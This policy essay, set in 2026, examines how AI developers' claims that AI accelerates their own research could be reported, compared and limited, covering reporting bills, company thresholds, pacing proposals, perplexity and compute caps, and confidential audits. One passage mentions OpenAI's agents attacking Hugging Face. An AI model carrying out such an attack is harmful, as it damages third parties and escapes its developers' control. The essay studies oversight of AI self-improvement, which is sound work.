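- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. They would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.
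- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, "when unprompted", that it can "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI.

The second bill mentions acceleration directly, but it doesn't quantify "materially". If Anthropic and OpenAI each applied their own safety threshold, the same model could trigger a report at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. The words "when unprompted" would also exclude most of what the companies now measure. Work at AL4 starts with a person's prompt, so a model could lead nearly all of a company's research without triggering a report.

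### A specimen report

A common report could fit on one page, and companies could use different methods as long as they all filled in the same fields. The version below combines Chan and colleagues' concern for definitions and protocols, Anthropic's plan for outside checks, and the carbon accounting rule that companies restate old values. The entries are for Anthropic's 26% figure and come from Anthropic's post and the accounts by 凤凰网, Mint and Business Today. "Blank" means the information isn't in these sources, though Anthropic may have it.

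| Field | Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| Value and period | 26% in August 2026 |
| Staff covered | **Blank**: whether it includes contractors and engineers who serve the whole company |
| Work covered | Model research and development, in 542 categories |
| Counting rule | AL4 or above: AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises |
| Denominator | All the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured. **Blank**: how much each task counts |
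| Method | Claude investigates how staff do the tasks; a separate Claude model rates them |
| Sample | About 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack and other documents. **Blank**: how Anthropic chose them |
| Changes since the last report | None, as this is the first edition |
| Earlier values, restated | Under 1% in February. **Blank**: whether the same judge rated both months using the same categories |
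| Uncertainty | **Blank**: no margin of error or rate of agreement between raters |
| Verified by | **Blank**: Anthropic plans outside monitoring, but the accounts name no one who checked this value |

Which blanks matter most depends on the comparison. Someone who wants to know whether Claude leads more of Anthropic's research than it did in February mainly needs the earlier values. Comparing Anthropic with another company would also require the staff covered and the weights, because the companies could differ on either.

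Outsiders can estimate part of the uncertainty. If the 15,000 tasks were a simple random sample and each counted equally, the margin of sampling error would be about 0.7 percentage points either way. The error from the judge's mistakes could be much larger. The result also depends on whether the judge rated tasks or categories. If it rated the 378 most detailed categories, and each counted equally, moving ten of them from AL3 to AL4 would add 2.6 points.

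The page could have a public and a government version, following Toner and colleagues' two tiers. The public version would contain everything in the table. The government version would add the number of tasks at each automation level in each category, so the government could recalculate the share with any weights it chose. If OpenAI supplied the same counts for the same categories, the government could compare the companies without either company seeing the other's data.

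Anthropic could fill in most of the blank fields without revealing any research. It could explain in a few sentences which staff it counted and how it weighted their tasks. It could fill in part of the uncertainty field by having a second judge rate a few hundred tasks. Only the last field requires someone from outside the company.

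## Whether governance needs comparisons between developers

Governments, outside evaluators and the companies themselves could use acceleration figures for five purposes, and some of these don't involve comparing companies at all.

A company can decide when it needs stronger safeguards by checking whether its own figure has passed a threshold. For this, it doesn't need to know how its rivals calculate theirs.

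Outsiders can track one company's figure over time to see whether AI's part in its research is growing, as long as the company keeps its method the same or restates its old figures when the method changes.

Researchers can estimate the industry's pace by following the best score that any company's model reaches on the same tests. They can't combine the companies' own figures, because one company's code share can't be averaged with another's agent hours. But the result can depend on which models are included. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up, for example, falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when it includes every developer's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In the second case,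 the tests would make Anthropic look further behind its rivals than it is, but could still show its own trend.

A regulator with few inspectors has to decide which company to visit first. It needs to rank the companies, but a rough ranking is enough because a mistake only delays a visit. The regulator would also want to know about each company's safeguards and recent incidents, which may matter more than its speedup.

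Enforcing a common limit is the most demanding use of these figures. The regulator has to measure every company on the same scale, and most accurately near the limit, where companies have the strongest reason to distort their figures. The regulator can't avoid comparing companies here, but it could compare something other than acceleration.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets the threshold at twice the 2018–2024 pace of progress. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that "progress" means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy referred to the world's most capable model, so a rival's progress could have counted towards the threshold.

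OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. The upper one, Critical, is fully automated AI R&D, shown by either an agent that does research at a superhuman level or a much faster rate of progress. That rate is a "generational" improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

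The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a threshold for AI that makes progress substantially faster than historical rates, but it didn't give a number.

The table applies these rules to companies where AI has sped up overall progress by different amounts. It assumes that progress was equally fast in all the baseline periods.

| Threshold | Progress 1.5x as fast | 2.5x | 6x for several months |
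|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 2x the rate of 2018–2024 | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| OpenAI, High: an assistant for every researcher | Probably crossed | Very probably crossed | Very probably crossed |
| OpenAI, Critical: 5x the pace of 2024 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Google DeepMind (2025): "substantially" faster | Unclear | Probably crossed | Crossed |

A company at 2.5x would therefore be past Anthropic's threshold but only halfway to the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an AI safety forum, criticises OpenAI for choosing 5x when Anthropic chose 2x. That comparison is a little unfair, since METR describes Anthropic's threshold as an early warning, while OpenAI's would stop development and can reasonably be higher. The post is more convincing when it objects that OpenAI never defines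 a generational improvement or says how many months "several" is. It also points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside evaluators. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so OpenAI may change all of this.

Thresholds that use a company's own baseline can also restrict the slower of two companies. Suppose company A's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capabilities index and now gain 20, while company B's used to gain 15 and now gain 24. A has reached 2x and B only 1.6x, although B's models are improving faster. A 2x threshold would therefore restrict the wrong company if the danger is that new abilities arrive faster than people can test them, but A's larger multiple may be the better warning if the danger is that AI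 is taking over the research.

The baseline may also include help from AI. For example, a company might gain 24 points a year now, compared with 14 in its baseline year, when it already used some AI, and 10 if it had never used AI. Its published speedup would be 1.7x, even though AI had made its progress 2.4 times as fast. A company that adopted AI early would reach its threshold later for that reason alone.

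### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

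According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, which could fall on either side of the threshold. Zvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote after reading her colleagues' November assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. METR itself says only that the July models may plausibly have crossed it.

METR's November figures don't settle whether AI has met Anthropic's threshold of 2x. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, its 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x implies that AI alone made progress 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast. The threshold is well inside that range. METR also measured from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold refers to 2018–2024. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The 1.9x would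 fall to about 1.5x if progress in METR's baseline period was 20% slower than in Anthropic's, and rise to 2.1x if it was 10% faster.

In November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. More data from OpenAI or Google wouldn't help much with that report, because the uncertainty is about Anthropic's past, how much of the change AI caused, and what the company's internal evidence means.

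### The case against requiring comparable figures

How dangerous a fast company is depends on what it does to keep its models under control. A company that triples both its pace and its capacity for testing may be safer than one that speeds up by half and leaves its safeguards unchanged. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view in the outline for legislation he published on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his proposal would let authorities block the training or use of a model that exceeds certain capability limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

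A company's safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, and a company will find that harder to accept if it thinks its competitors aren't doing the same. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic warns of a situation in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and responsible ones lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't commit to alone. So even a company that judges itself only against its own baseline needs some idea of how it compares with others.

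Outsiders may only need consistent trends within each company's figures, at least at first. OpenAI has published scores for how well its models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls for other companies to do the same. He doesn't mind if their numbers can't be compared at first, because he thinks the trend within one family of models matters most.

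A consistent trend can still miss a great deal. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training that the score doesn't cover, so someone who followed only this score would have thought that OpenAI had stalled. A second measure at OpenAI would have corrected that impression without a matching figure from Anthropic. The example therefore supports watching more than one trend, but it doesn't show that the trends must be comparable between companies.

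A uniform measure also favours some ways of building AI over others. If regulators limited only how well models predict text, a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by focusing on the later stages of training. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, says that standards must accommodate different technical approaches. Companies could meet this objection by reporting one common measure alongside their own. The regulator would then have to weigh several measures against each other, which would bring back some of the discretion that a common measure is meant to remove. Altman and Brockman concede that interpreting the standards will always take some judgement.

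Finally, a public ranking could make the race worse. The company at the top would have proof for investors and recruits that it is pulling ahead, and the others would have a target to beat. This worry has grown since Anthropic listed its shares in November. Rivals could also learn how to go faster from a detailed comparison, which is McCandlish's reason for redacting METR's evidence. But the size of a speedup reveals much less than its causes, and Anthropic did let METR publish the size. Companies sometimes disclose more, as OpenAI did when it released its prediction scores even though competitors can use them to judge where it stands. The danger of a race is a good reason not to publish a ranking of speedups, but a weaker reason to keep the same figures from a regulator.

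### The case for requiring them

Someone who reads that AI makes a company's progress 1.7 times as fast can't tell from that figure alone whether the speedup is unusual. Figures from other companies would help with that, but they wouldn't show whether the 1.7 is right. In two cases, access to one company or its model did more to help METR assess the company's claims than a comparison could have. METR learned how uncertain Anthropic's August statement was by reading the private report, and it accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report partly because it had tested the model itself.

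Fairness is a better argument. If the law attaches a duty to a certain speedup, two companies in the same position should have the same duty. Under the companies' present thresholds they wouldn't, as the example of the company at 2.5x shows. This is a strong reason not to write those thresholds into law. It has less force against duties that don't depend on a speedup, such as assessing the risks of every new model or admitting outside evaluators.

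It also matters which company is ahead, because its models are the first to have new and untested abilities. Regulators can find this out in part by testing models directly, without acceleration figures. They would need access to unreleased models, since The Indian Express reports that METR found three such models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. But another company may be ahead next year. Suppose company B is three months behind company A but progresses 1.5 times as fast. It gains half a month on A every month, so it catches up after six months. To predict this, a regulator has to compare the two companies' rates of progress on the same scale, but doesn't have to know how much of either rate is due to AI.

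An agreement to slow down raises the same problem for the companies. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman and Brockman write that they increasingly make such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that slows down may fear that it is only losing its lead if it cannot see whether others are slowing down too. However, the companies could check each other's actions instead of their speed, because it is much easier to verify that a rival has stopped a training run than that its research has slowed by a third.

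### The calls for pacing in 2026

Company leaders' proposals in the second half of 2026 give a practical test of these arguments. On 18 August, OpenAI set out its own plans in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited its agents' attack on Hugging Face, early evidence that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, and rapid progress in its internal research. On 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

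*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this call into five principles for legislation. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The fourth is a speed limit meant to keep AI from improving itself without people, and the fifth would pace progress across the industry. The first three can be applied without comparing companies, as long as the law specifies which models they cover.

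The speed limit is a waiting period. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom. This rule is attractive because days are measured the same way at every company, so nobody has to estimate a speedup. It does require common definitions of when training ends and what counts as using a model for research.

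The same wait can still affect two companies differently. Suppose company A finishes a new model every 45 days and company B every 180 days. With a 90-day wait, A's researchers would always work with a model two generations behind its newest. B's researchers would be one generation behind half the time and up to date the other half. That difference may be appropriate, since A is moving faster. But A could also appear to be fewer generations behind by releasing fewer, larger updates, so the regulator would have to decide what counts as a new model.

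Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up about half its lead. An evaluator inside the company could confirm the dates, but that wouldn't establish that the delay slows Anthropic's progress by six weeks, because its researchers can use the time to improve the training recipe.

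Pacing the frontier as a whole does need a shared yardstick, and OpenAI has proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.) OpenAI reports its logarithm:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

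Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and a score of 0.69 means 50%.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities OpenAI saw at different scores. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at about 0.99, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91. Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better.

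Such a limit would avoid two of the hardest problems with acceleration figures. It needs no baseline, because it applies to how capable a model is, not how much faster it arrived. It also applies whether or not AI did the work. OpenAI says its scores improved much faster in 2026, mainly because of long-term research and compute investment and only partly because of automation. If the worry is that safety research can't keep up, fast progress is equally dangerous whatever caused it.

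Perplexity scores have the same comparability problem, though. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its scores on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also says companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

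One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose A's model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, where lower is better, for a total of 200. B's model splits the same passage into 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95 per token, for a total of 190. A's model has the better score per token, but B's model predicted the passage better. Dividing the totals by characters instead of tokens gives 0.20 for A and 0.19 for B, which correctly ranks B's model first.

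An outside tester could therefore solve much of the problem by measuring the perplexity per character of every company's models on the same secret text. The companies' own measurements could never be as comparable, because each company uses text that resembles its own training data. Even then, two models with equal perplexity can differ greatly once their developers have trained them to reason, so the limit would also need a test of finished models.

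Some critics want to go further than pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would still require a way to measure how powerful models are, since somebody would have to decide which ones are too powerful.

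### Limits on compute, training runs or time horizons

Compute is easier to compare than acceleration, because it can be counted in calculations at every company and inspectors can check the total against the number of chips. A law could cap the number of calculations in one training run, or how much that number grows from one run to the next.

But compute captures too little of what makes models improve. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a rule that kept training compute growing at its old rate would still have allowed progress to double. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to compute because much of the acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same compute.

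In a simple example, better methods normally triple what companies get out of each unit of compute every year. Company A improves at this rate. At company B, AI doubles the pace, so B makes two years' progress in one, a ninefold gain. If both train at the same compute cap, after a year A's largest run achieves what would have taken three times the compute at the start, and B's achieves what would have taken nine times. The cap therefore restrains B less, even though both companies comply.

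Counting or delaying training runs has a similar weakness. A company barred from starting a new pretraining run can continue training an existing model, and companies would disagree about when that becomes a new run. Limits on runs are still useful for slowing development temporarily, because an inspector can verify compliance within days. They become less useful the longer they last, because companies have more time to find other ways to improve their models.

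The forum post that criticises OpenAI's threshold proposes a limit on ability. A company would halt when its model's time horizon on METR's tasks passes two months. An independent body would test every model on the same tasks, so the results would be on the same scale. But METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours. Two months is about 340 working hours, roughly 20 times as long, so the independent body would first have to build and time a much harder set of tasks.

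### Common definitions and confidential comparison

Companies could adopt common definitions while each keeps its own baseline. Each would measure progress on the same index, use the same baseline years, state how much of the change it attributes to AI, and restate old values when its method changes. Every company's threshold would then be the same multiple, removing the gap between Anthropic's 2x and OpenAI's 5x.

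This wouldn't solve the problem of a company whose past progress was slow, so the rule could have a second trigger based on the absolute rate of progress. In the earlier example, a limit of 2x or 22 points a year would catch both A, which has doubled its pace, and B, which gains 24 points a year. The second trigger requires all companies to use the same index. Anthropic and OpenAI currently each run their own version of Epoch AI's index, so an outside tester would have to run a single version on both companies' models, including unreleased ones.

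An auditor could also compare companies in confidence. It would see each company's index scores, perplexity and estimates of AI's contribution, but tell the public only whether each company is within the limit. Rivals would learn little from this, and companies would have no public ranking to compete over. The regulator could also receive the order of the companies, to help it decide where to send inspectors. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor. METR's assessment of Anthropic already has this problem. Infobae reports that, because most of the key evidence is redacted, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Two auditors reaching their verdicts separately would help, though both would depend on what the companies showed them.

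The auditor would sometimes be unable to tell whether a company was over the limit. If the limit were 2x and the auditor's estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, any company it measured between about 1.7x and 2.4x could be over or under the limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic falls in that range. The rule would have to state in advance how to treat such cases. Counting them as over the limit gives companies a reason to provide better data, while counting them as within it lets a company near the limit benefit from keeping its evidence vague.
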